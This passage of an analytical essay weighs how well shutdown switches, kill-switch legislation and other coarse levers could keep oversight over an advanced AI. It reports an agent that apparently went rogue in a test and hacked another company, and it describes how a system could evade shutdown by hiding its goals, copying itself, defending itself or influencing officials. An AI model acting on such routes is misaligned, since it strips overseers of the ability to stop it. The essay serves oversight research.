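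These are diminishing returns, but smaller measurement errors would still keep lengthening the forecast. Quantum mechanics sets a ceiling because it rules out perfectly precise measurement. AI Impacts, the research group that published the post, illustrates this with pinball. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240-million-fold, to the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position to within less than an atom's width, which makes it impossible to predict more than 12 bounces.

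Even this low ceiling leaves some room above human ability. Someone who can judge the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces, so a perfect forecaster can predict six times as many.

Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. Whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic is an open question. If it is, precise, long-term control over a person would be harder. But manipulation rarely needs that much precision. One commenter on the post points out that ordinary people manipulate each other all the time, and a con artist doesn't need to predict a victim's exact words days in advance.

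The more general reply is that steering something doesn't require predicting it far ahead. In the weather example, if someone could correct the error every hour, it would double between corrections and then shrink again, so a one-hour forecast would be enough to keep the weather on course indefinitely. Expert pinball players similarly keep the ball where they can still control it. A comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that the better someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but argues that this wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

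The reply is correct, but steering requires continued contact. Someone who corrects an error every hour has to see the system and act on it every hour. If they lose contact for a day, an error that doubles every hour grows to about 17 million times its original size. Coarse levers such as cutting a network connection break this contact, so chaos makes them somewhat more effective against an AI whose plans need constant adjustment, though not against one that has already finished what it needed to do.

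Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post adds that opponents who can correct course more often can undo a system's influence with much less intelligence than it has. They can also become unpredictable by acting at random. If a guard rolls a die to decide when to inspect a datacentre, a superintelligence that can't see or affect the die can predict the inspection no better than a burglar can. All this helps the overseers most in a long contest, because a system that needs only a few seconds to get past a lever doesn't need a long forecast.

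### Limits set by the task: chess at odds

Extra intelligence gains little at tasks people already do almost perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses, or tasks nobody can do well, such as predicting a pinball's thirteenth bounce. AI Impacts notes that humans might not be at much of a disadvantage if they were close to the ceiling on many skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI. The disadvantage would be serious if they were far below it on many important skills.

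Skill can probably affect contests over oversight levers, but people start with most of the resources. Chess games at material odds, in which the stronger player starts without a piece, offer a way to measure how much skill can make up for missing resources. Volunteers have developed versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero for such games and put them online for anyone to play against.

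The results have surprised strong players. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) describes a match between Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, and Leela, which played without one of its knights. Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost the other 13. Players in the world's top 50 had previously played 80 games against the same version without winning any. Later that year, Nakamura played Leela without one of its rooks, a larger handicap. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he expected the extra material to make more of a difference but still lost the match. A very fast match against Leela without its queen was tied.

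The latest results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Leela's operator offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong achieved a winning score, and he lost more games than he won on the first day.

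Players do much better against Leela when they have more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a prize tournament that gave each player 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. The table counts a draw as half a point.

| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 14–2 (88%) |
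| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 (68%) |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | World top 50, average rating 2714 | 44.5–14.5 (75%) |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Xiong | 14–20 (41%) |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 22–9 (71%) |

Leela scored about as well against the Jerusalem players as against members of the world's top 50, although the Jerusalem players were rated more than 500 points lower on average. Their extra time made up for most of the difference. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that with this much time, an international master rated about 2400 would break even against Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes a slow match in which Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew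 the rest.

These results are a reason not to be confident that a large material advantage is enough. For decades, people who knew chess well wrongly thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent in a slow game. People's intuitions about which advantages no intelligence could overcome are likely to be worse outside chess, where they have had less practice judging them.

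Removing enough pieces still makes the game hopeless for any engine, as when it has only a king against a king and queen. The ceiling on the handicap an engine can overcome was higher than experts thought, and it depends on how long the weaker player has to think.

How players lost their advantage is also relevant to levers. In the queen-for-knight games, it took more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela. A player with a 99% chance of avoiding a serious mistake on each move would have only about a 49% chance of avoiding one over 70 moves. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by an engine. The winners simplified the position. Leela avoids even exchanges to prevent this because, as Kaufman explains, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

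All this favours levers that take few steps and little reasoning to use. Opening a circuit breaker is more like a one-move checkmate than a 70-move endgame. A pessimist can reply that the contest starts long before anyone touches the breaker. The system may have spent months influencing what people notice and whom they trust, and the longer this goes on, the more chances people have to make a mistake. The length of the contest depends on how much people have settled in advance about what to look for and when to cut the power.

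Chess also differs from a contest over oversight levers in some ways that favor the AI and others that favor its overseers. The chessboard is fixed, whereas a real system could gain resources from outside. Leela's odds bots, though, had played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers kept improving them during that time. A system trying to get past a particular power switch might rehearse in a simulation, but it wouldn't get a million attempts at the real switch.

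### The time experiments take

A chess engine can calculate the result of any move from the rules, but a system acting in the physical world often has to try something to find out what happens. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, gives drug development as an example. Chemists need days or weeks to make a new molecule, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Running many trials at once produces more results, but doesn't make a five-year trial finish sooner.

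A lack of evidence can limit what even a genius can discover. Luuk argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the notation, astronomical records and experimental results that later physicists built on. A superintelligence would likewise start with the knowledge of its time and have to extend it by experiment.

Luuk turns this into a mathematical model in which intelligence is skill at choosing what to test next. A searcher faces a pool of options, and a fraction r of them are productive. With probability β, the searcher identifies and tests the best productive option. Otherwise it picks an option at random, which is productive with probability r. Its total chance of picking a productive option is therefore

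π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

A searcher with β = 0 picks entirely at random, and one with β = 1 always picks correctly. Every test takes the same time, so if two searchers face the same pool, the smarter one's speed advantage M is the ratio of their chances:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

Suppose β is 0.9 for the smarter searcher and 0.1 for the other, and a tenth of the options are productive. The smarter searcher picks a productive option with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the other does so with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The smarter searcher is therefore about 4.8 times as likely to pick one.

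The smarter searcher's advantage, M, depends on r, the fraction of options that are productive. If every option is productive, choosing well gains nothing and M is 1. If half are productive, M is about 1.7, and if one in a hundred is, M is about 8.3. As r approaches zero, M approaches β_high/β_low, which is 9 here, so the smarter searcher can never be more than nine times as fast at finding the next productive option, however hard the problem is.

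To see how this works over a longer search, Luuk simulated agents exploring 100 possible discoveries, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. Most settings also included useless options that wasted time. In some settings, ten of the discoveries lay behind approval gates, which made each take 20 times as long to test in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran each of five intelligence levels 100 times in six settings. The table gives the average time that three of the levels took to make every improvement they could find.

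| Setting | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most knowledge in place, no useless options | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge in place, many useless options | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
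| Physical with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

The first two rows show what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Adding useless options raises the smarter agent's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times, mostly because the other agent wastes more time. The smarter agent's speed hardly changes. So a large advantage doesn't imply fast progress, and people who expect a superintelligence to be both far ahead of humans and very quick have to argue for each separately.

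This rightly corrects careless arguments, but it is less reassuring for overseers than it seems. Suppose people need 50 time units to notice a search for a flaw and stop it. In the second row, they stop the ordinary agent, which needs about 98 units to find the flaw, but are far too late to stop the smarter one, which needs 13. The smarter agent succeeds even though the useless options barely changed its speed.

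Luuk also concludes that approval gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital setting, gates make the smarter agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary one only 1.6 times as long, so the smarter agent's advantage falls from 8.6 to 2.8 times. But the gates add only about 41 time units for the smarter agent, compared with about 56 for the ordinary one. The proportional slowdown is larger for the smarter agent because it wasted so little time before, and it still finishes well ahead. The gates do give overseers 41 more time units, which could be enough to intervene.

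That benefit depends on the simulation's assumption that no agent can bypass a gate, which is what the universal exploitability premise denies.

The physical floor has a similar origin. A perfect searcher needs 902 time units in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. Each physical test takes 100 units and each digital test takes one, so the searcher performs about nine tests either way, and almost all of the difference comes from the test time that Luuk set. How much protection the floor gives depends on the length of a time unit. If a unit is an hour, 902 units are more than five weeks, but if it is a second, they are 15 minutes. The model supports the idea that slow tests slow everyone down, but finding out how slow the relevant tests are requires looking at the actual task.

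Luuk found that raising β from 0.9 to 1 made agents only 2% to 12% faster, and took this to confirm that intelligence was close to saturation. But this ceiling is built into the model, because intelligence (β) can't exceed 1 by definition, and an agent that already chooses correctly more than 90% of the time has almost nothing left to gain. The model assumes that a perfect searcher knows which untested idea is best, which no real system could always know. But it also assumes that the searcher can't design better tests. If one experiment could confirm three ideas at once, the searcher would need about a third as many experiments, which would lower the floor. Luuk accepts that the simulation also leaves out better instruments, which could make later tests much faster.

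The cap of nine also depends on which two searchers are compared. It rises to 100 if the weaker searcher's β is 0.009 instead of 0.1, and to 1,000 if β is 0.0009. The cap grows without limit as β approaches zero, so the model doesn't rule out an enormous gap. In the digital simulation, the agents with β of 0.009 and 0.0009 took about 55 and 77 times as long as the smarter one. Nobody has measured where people would fall on this scale against a superintelligence, so there is no reason to expect a factor of nine rather than a thousand.

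The model does support the narrower claim that when getting past a lever requires new knowledge of the physical world, intelligence alone can't eliminate the time the system needs. Getting past many levers doesn't require such knowledge, because the contest is purely digital or the system already knows enough. In those cases, any limit on how fast the system can get past the lever has to come from the lever itself.

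### Human ability as the ceiling

Luuk's scale runs from random guessing to perfection but doesn't place humans on it. If the best people were already close to perfection, even a superintelligence couldn't get far ahead. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a similar argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence always depends on its surroundings, including a body, a culture and the available tools. If a better brain were enough to gain great power, he reasoned, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have solved major problems and taken over the world.

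Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that people's brains all have roughly the same size and the same basic design, so the differences between them are small compared with the differences that are possible. Nobody has had a brain 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. It would be a mistake to conclude from the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket that no human could reach the Moon.

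Yudkowsky's best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It started with no human games and within three days was far better than any human, although people had accumulated their knowledge of Go over many generations. The best human play had looked like a ceiling only because no one had met a stronger player.

This means we can't infer the limits of intelligence from human limits. It is weaker evidence of how far a system could get in the rest of the world, because AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games quickly and learn the exact result of each. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't surpass human reasoning and science in the same way. The slow pace of experiments may be one such reason in science, but it wouldn't apply to analyzing data that people have already collected.

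Chollet also argued that improving one part of a system leaves other parts as bottlenecks. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He suggests that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but their computers didn't, AI progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. In that case 95% of the extra speed would have no effect, but a year of progress would still take only about a week. Both writers accept that returns diminish, but they disagree about how much gain remains.

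In 2026, mathematics provided stronger evidence than Go. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the result. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about which calculations need impractically many steps. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the field's most important result of the year so far.

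Experts had worked on these problems for decades without solving them, so the best human performance is not the ceiling in formal domains such as mathematics. Machines had already surpassed the best humans at chess and Go, but research mathematics has no fixed board and often requires new ideas. Anyone who hopes that intelligence levels off at about human level now has to explain why it would in other domains when it didn't in mathematics.

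A computer can check a formal proof step by step, and a failed attempt uses only computing time, so mathematics has the fast, reliable feedback that made AlphaGo Zero possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on such verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Luuk treats mathematics as the exception to the limit set by experiments, but adds that a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds something with it. Getting past an oversight lever resembles mathematics when it involves finding flaws in software that the system can copy and test in private, but much less so when it involves a particular group of officials, whom nobody can copy and who may remember a failed attempt.

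### Where a ceiling would have to be

Yudkowsky accepts that even the smartest mind can't expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy, but he argues that having limits doesn't make it harmless. His analogy is a supernova, whose heat is finite but still far too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

The main reply to every argument from ceilings is that a ceiling protects people only if it lies below the level of intelligence at which their levers fail. That level varies greatly. Some levers fail against human-level intelligence or less. Hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in 2015, and fraudsters regularly talk employees into approving payments. A ceiling just above human level wouldn't save a lever that depends on similar computer networks or on one trusting employee. At the other extreme, the overseers of an AI buried in concrete don't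 need a ceiling at all. The height of the ceiling matters for the levers in between, such as a well-designed power switch on a system that people use every day.

The supernova comparison doesn't settle where the ceiling lies for those levers. People know roughly how hot a supernova is and how much heat a suit can take, but they don't know how far a system's advantage could grow or how much of an advantage each lever can withstand. The possibility that the ceiling is too high is enough to defeat the claim that limits make people safe. But claim C requires showing that the ceiling is high enough to defeat every lever and that people can actually build systems that capable.

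Diminishing returns also affect the overseers. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky takes the game as evidence that human minds don't combine efficiently, which suggests that people can't close a capability gap just by assigning more of them to oversight. But Kasparov's opponents had to agree on the best move in a difficult position on each turn. A large group can more easily carry out a simple rule agreed on in advance, such as cutting the power whenever an alarm sounds. Extra people are then useful as independent checks, even if they add little to the group's intelligence.

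How much time diminishing returns give people depends on how fast the AI's capability grows. Suppose an AI gains 100 rating points against a lever's guard each time its capability doubles, and the lever fails once the AI leads by 800 points. If the AI and the guard start level, the lever fails after eight doublings, when the AI is 256 times as capable as it was at the start. If each doubling takes six months, the lever lasts four years, and strengthening it by 100 points adds six months. But if the first doubling takes six months and the AI speeds up its own development so that each later one takes half as long as the one before, all eight take just under a year, and strengthening the lever by 100 points adds less than a day.

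## Shutdown and other physical levers

Ceilings and diminishing returns limit what a running system can achieve, whereas shutdown stops it from running at all. All of an AI's reasoning takes place on chips. These need a steady supply of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that pumps and fans have to carry away. A datacentre drawing 100 megawatts gives off enough heat to bring 1,000 tonnes of cold water to the boil in about an hour, so if its cooling stops, its chips soon have to switch off to avoid damage. People can therefore stop a system by taking away its chips, its electricity or its cooling.

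Cutting a system's electricity is the best case for coarse levers because the argument for it doesn't depend on the capability gap. The chess engine Leela can still calculate as well as ever when it plays without its queen, but a system without electricity can't compute a response. It can only benefit from whatever it arranged beforehand.

Over longer periods a system also needs upkeep. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate across the world: datacentres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. People still build, run and repair almost all of it. If a tenth of a system's chips broke down each year and nobody replaced them, only about 35% would still work after ten years. Vermeer (2025) therefore imagines a threatening AI that can function without human maintainers in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*,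 a report for the research organisation RAND. Until machines can do that work, a system that got rid of people would eventually stop. But this dependence matters only to a system that needs to last, and it takes effect far too slowly to interrupt an attack.

Stopping a system quickly is easy if people know where it runs and control the building. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Vermeer calling a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", because it amounts to unplugging a cable. Cutting the grid connection alone isn't enough, since datacentres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails.

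The physical argument therefore holds at any capability gap. A system stops if people cut off every machine it can run on, but the argument doesn't establish that they will know which machines those are and cut them off in time.

### What makes a system hard to stop

*Can't we just unplug it?* is an essay prompted by a meeting at the UK's Foreign Office, where officials asked that question. It lists six properties that make any system hard to stop, without considering whether the system has a reason to resist: rapid gains in power, being hard to notice, robustness, people's dependence on it, active defence, and expansion by copying or growth. Enough of any one of these can make a system hard to stop. The table combines robustness and expansion because both leave a system running in many places.

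| Property | Step it weakens most | What makes it grow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid gains | Noticing and deciding | Intelligence and deployment |
| Being hard to notice | Noticing | Mainly intelligence |
| Being in many places | Taking effect | Deployment at first, intelligence later |
| People's dependence | Deciding | Mainly deployment |
| Active defence | Taking effect | Intelligence, plus the access people grant |

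A system can gain power too quickly for people to stop it, even if they have every means of doing so. Intelligence adds to that speed if the system can improve itself, but the essay notes that human engineering and investment have produced very fast growth without self-improvement. The essay calls faster shutdown mechanisms a minor palliative, which seems too dismissive. If a system started as one copy and doubled every hour, people who took 12 hours to respond would face 4,096 copies, compared with 64 if they took six.

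People can also fail to notice that a system is becoming powerful, or notice its power but not its goals. This failure depends most directly on the capability gap, because a system can hide an unintended goal better the further it is ahead of the people and tools watching it. People can counter this by building tools that show what happens inside a model, or by keeping models they can't explain out of important jobs. According to the essay, watching behaviour can't give general guarantees about a system whose workings nobody understands.

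A system usually runs in many places because engineers designed it that way, so that no single failure would stop everything. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple datacentres. A company that controls all those datacentres can still switch off its own model, but shutdown becomes much harder when no single party controls all the machines. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, says that people trying to stop a program that spreads by itself would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device. If a system ran at 20 sites and each shutdown had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of shutting down all 20 would be only about 36%. Whether a system can spread by itself depends on its ability and on how freely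 people let it act on other computers.

Dependence has much less to do with intelligence. A mediocre payment system that everyone uses is harder to shut down than a brilliant one that nobody uses. Papernot expects that as AI spreads through businesses and institutions, cutting off its computing power will also halt their legitimate work, at an "enormous" cost. *Can't we just unplug it?* adds that anyone who values that work has a reason to oppose a shutdown. The paper predicts that this pressure will matter sooner than the other properties, partly because some people will become emotionally attached to AI systems.

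A system could actively defend itself with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection. A more capable system could use all of these better, but it may not have to acquire them all itself, because people may give it some, for example by putting it in charge of an army's weapons.

Developers have commercial reasons to build systems that are fast, robust and widely used. They have less reason to build systems that hide, defend themselves or spread, though a misaligned system would have reason to do all three. The essay therefore predicts that these behaviors will appear later, probably once systems understand their own situation. If that is right, ordinary business decisions could create the first obstacles to shutdown before there is any capability gap.

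Gruetzemacher similarly separates a hostile system's capability from how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A very capable system that has only just escaped may still depend on machines that people can identify, so shutdown can work for a short period. A swarm of modestly capable agents running on devices everywhere can be very hard to eradicate. People therefore can't predict from the capability gap alone whether shutdown will work.

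### RAND's three last resorts

Vermeer's report covers what people could do after that short period. In its scenario, a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The report examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

The most violent option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, sending electromagnetic pulses towards the ground that might destroy the electronics the AI runs on. At full strength, a pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could ruin small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities would have especially good shielding. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's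 land would take around 150 detonations.

The pulses could cripple power grids and communications that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. The plan makes sense only if the pulses work, the warheads are available, the AI suffers more than humanity does, and nobody responds with a nuclear attack. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold, and concludes that the option may not be viable.

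A global Internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI's copies from spreading and coordinating. Authorities could try to disrupt the system that routes traffic between networks, disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect cables and exchanges. The directory looks like the easiest target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States and the other three in allied countries. But other computers keep copies of its records, so many lookups would still work for about a day. The directory also exists for human convenience, so a capable AI might not need it.

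Stopping the Internet's routing system would require control of most of the world's largest network providers, many of them outside the United States. The Internet also has more than 1,000 exchanges and about 600 active or planned undersea cables, plus satellites and private connections, and Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect them all fast enough. Even a partial shutdown could disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the military. A successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to eradicate it without using the Internet to coordinate.

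People could also fight the rogue AI with other AI programs. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread through computers and use up their capacity, leaving less for the rogue AI. Another would hunt the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than pulses or an Internet shutdown, although nobody has shown that they would. A hunter could have whole datacentres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find. But if people restricted the hunter tightly enough to keep control of it, it might be too weak to win, and if they didn't, it could become a second rogue AI.

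Vermeer concludes that existing tools, even in combination, may not offer an effective solution. More options could become available if governments planned together before a crisis.

This is weaker evidence against physical levers than it might seem, because the report deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to datacentres. It suggests using those instead of a pulse when people can identify the targets. Hall quotes Vermeer making the same distinction. Vermeer says that stopping an AI globally would be "an almost impossible thing to do", but that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. The report shows that people have few good physical options left once a system has spread.

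### Why the coarsest levers cost the most

Of RAND's three options, the AI programs would do the least damage to people, but they have to defeat the rogue system, so a large capability gap could make them fail. A nuclear pulse would do the most damage, but its effect doesn't depend on outwitting the AI. The tradeoff exists because people and AI systems depend on the same electricity and networks. The AI's intelligence gives it little advantage against an indiscriminate lever, but such a lever also disables everything else.

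A switch on a single datacentre largely avoids this problem, because the AI is physically separate from most of what people need. That separation disappears if the AI spreads beyond the building, or if a hospital comes to depend on what runs there.

The cost of a lever affects how sure people have to be before they pull it. Suppose people think there is a probability p that a system is about to cause a catastrophe that would do damage H. They have a lever that costs C and prevents the catastrophe with probability s. Pulling the lever prevents p × s × H of damage on average, so it is worth the cost only if

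p > C / (s × H)

The table applies this to a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, using invented figures for three levers.

| Lever | Cost | Chance it works | Probability of catastrophe needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause one company's model | $1 billion | 90% | 0.01% |
| Shut down much of the Internet | $1 trillion | 50% | 20% |
| Nuclear pulses | $5 trillion | 20% | Over 100% |

On these figures, even a very slight suspicion would justify pausing the model, but shutting down the Internet would require strong evidence. Nuclear electromagnetic pulses wouldn't be worthwhile even if catastrophe were certain. Dependence on the model can make cheap levers expensive. If so many businesses relied on it that a pause cost $100 billion, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify pausing would rise a hundredfold, to about 1%.

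A pessimist can object that human extinction is far worse than losing $10 trillion, so even a small probability of it would justify using a ruinous lever. That follows from the formula, and it is a good reason for officials to hesitate less than they would in other emergencies. But they still have to believe the probability estimate, and a lever that could start a nuclear war might do nearly as much harm as the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

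A shutdown also does more harm the longer people have to maintain it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a hostile system from removing it. If people restore power and networks before they have removed the system, the threat returns, and a capable system may have prepared for this. People could leave the networks off indefinitely or replace them, but Gruetzemacher considers this unlikely unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence.

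People can reduce their hesitation to shut a system down by deciding in advance when to do it. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher thinks operators could install similar circuit breakers for AI now, with little political difficulty. Circuit breakers generally don't suit critical infrastructure, where a false alarm would itself be a disaster. There, Gruetzemacher recommends making food, medicine and power supplies better able to withstand a shutdown, since officials are more likely to order one if they know that people will get through it.

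### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

Most politicians who call for an AI kill switch want something much milder than RAND's options. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack that compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed legislation days later.

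The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the company would carry out the order. The bill does not provide a way to shut off the power grid or the Internet.

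An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, so a company couldn't keep its model running by appealing. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from the model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in penalties, although the government could also take it to court.

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that an incident had occurred. The bill's definition of an incident includes deaths, but also interference with a shutdown instruction, hiding from monitoring and pursuing an unintended goal. Somebody has to discover the incident first, so the better a system hides, the less likely the Secretary is to have grounds for an order. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time if a system can spread within hours.

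The bill also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. That makes sense for experiments in a sealed environment, where testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. But it is unclear whether the Hugging Face hack would have counted, since it began in a test but reached another company's computers. An order to one company also couldn't stop copies of an AI on machines the company doesn't control.

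Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed a separate AI Emergency Button Act. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* describes it as requiring AI companies to build an emergency off switch for their superintelligent models. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) describes it as letting the government shut down any system that looked dangerous. A duty to build a switch is different from a power to order its use, and neither account identifies an official who would hold that power.

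On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul argued that Congress needed more facts before regulating a technology that affects the whole economy, and asked whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would need a switch. His question about which systems the law should cover is reasonable, but it is separate from whether a switch would stop a dangerous system.

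Two days earlier, Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, had reported that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The superintelligences in the headline are American, and their location does limit what a British switch could do. British authorities couldn't order the shutdown of a datacentre in Virginia. They could try to block access to a foreign system, but it would keep running. They could still order the shutdown of a datacentre in Britain, so a switch could stop a system running there.

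Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning neural network pioneer, told CNN the same week that a kill switch won't hold up in the long run, according to The News International. Hinton is talking about later systems, so his claim is compatible with Vermeer's view that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Together, their views support installing switches now without counting on them as AI improves.

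These disputes were still open on 20 October, when Frazier (2026) argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remained dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bill answers the first two questions on paper, but gives the Secretary a lot of discretion over when a shutdown is justified. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

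### Which step fails first

As the capability gap grows, people are likely to fail first at noticing that a system is dangerous, because spotting a hidden goal takes more intelligence when the system is cleverer, while cutting a cable does not. Suppose they have a 95% chance of noticing the danger, a 90% chance of then deciding to shut the system down, and a 99% chance of succeeding if they try. Shutdown then works about 85% of the time. If the system becomes so good at hiding that they notice the danger only 20% of the time, and the other two chances stay the same, shutdown works about 18% of the time.

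People can fail to order a shutdown even without a capability gap. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even one that is trivial to build, because shutting a system down costs them money and puts them behind competitors. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In a real attack, government officials might at first see only failing computers, and would have to work out that an AI was responsible before they could consider shutting it down. A more capable system could make its role harder to detect, and could also influence the officials, though it wouldn't need to if nobody suspected it.

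Physical action is probably the last lever to fail, often because people waited too long to use it. Pessimists usually expect shutdown to fail because the system has time to spread from a building people control to machines outside their control while they hesitate or suspect nothing.

Engineers can strengthen the physical step by making shutdown the default. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that datacentre chips could run only while they receive a message from the authorities every minute. Gruetzemacher likewise wants circuit breakers that disconnect the system if they fail themselves. The messages would have to be extremely reliable, because if one in a million were lost, a datacentre would shut down unnecessarily about once every two years. People could then stop the machines without having to reach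 them, but the authorities would keep sending messages to a system they had no reason to suspect.

People can use a coarse lever with little understanding of the AI system only if it causes little disruption. Nobody will shut down a country's power grid over a vague suspicion. The more disruptive a lever is, the more people have to learn about the system before they use it, and a large capability gap makes that harder. People therefore do better to use less disruptive local switches early, on weak evidence, while the system is still on machines they control.

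## Laws, approvals and divided authority as levers

A local switch is useful only while the system stays on machines people control. Institutions largely decide what a system can reach, and these decisions are oversight levers too. For example, a bank chooses which software may move money, and a regulator chooses which companies' cars may drive themselves on public roads. Many of these levers are coarse, and they can work even when nobody suspects the system.

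### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for relying on institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the word "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability and power, and they define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they now have the knowledge and tools to alter the planet's climate.

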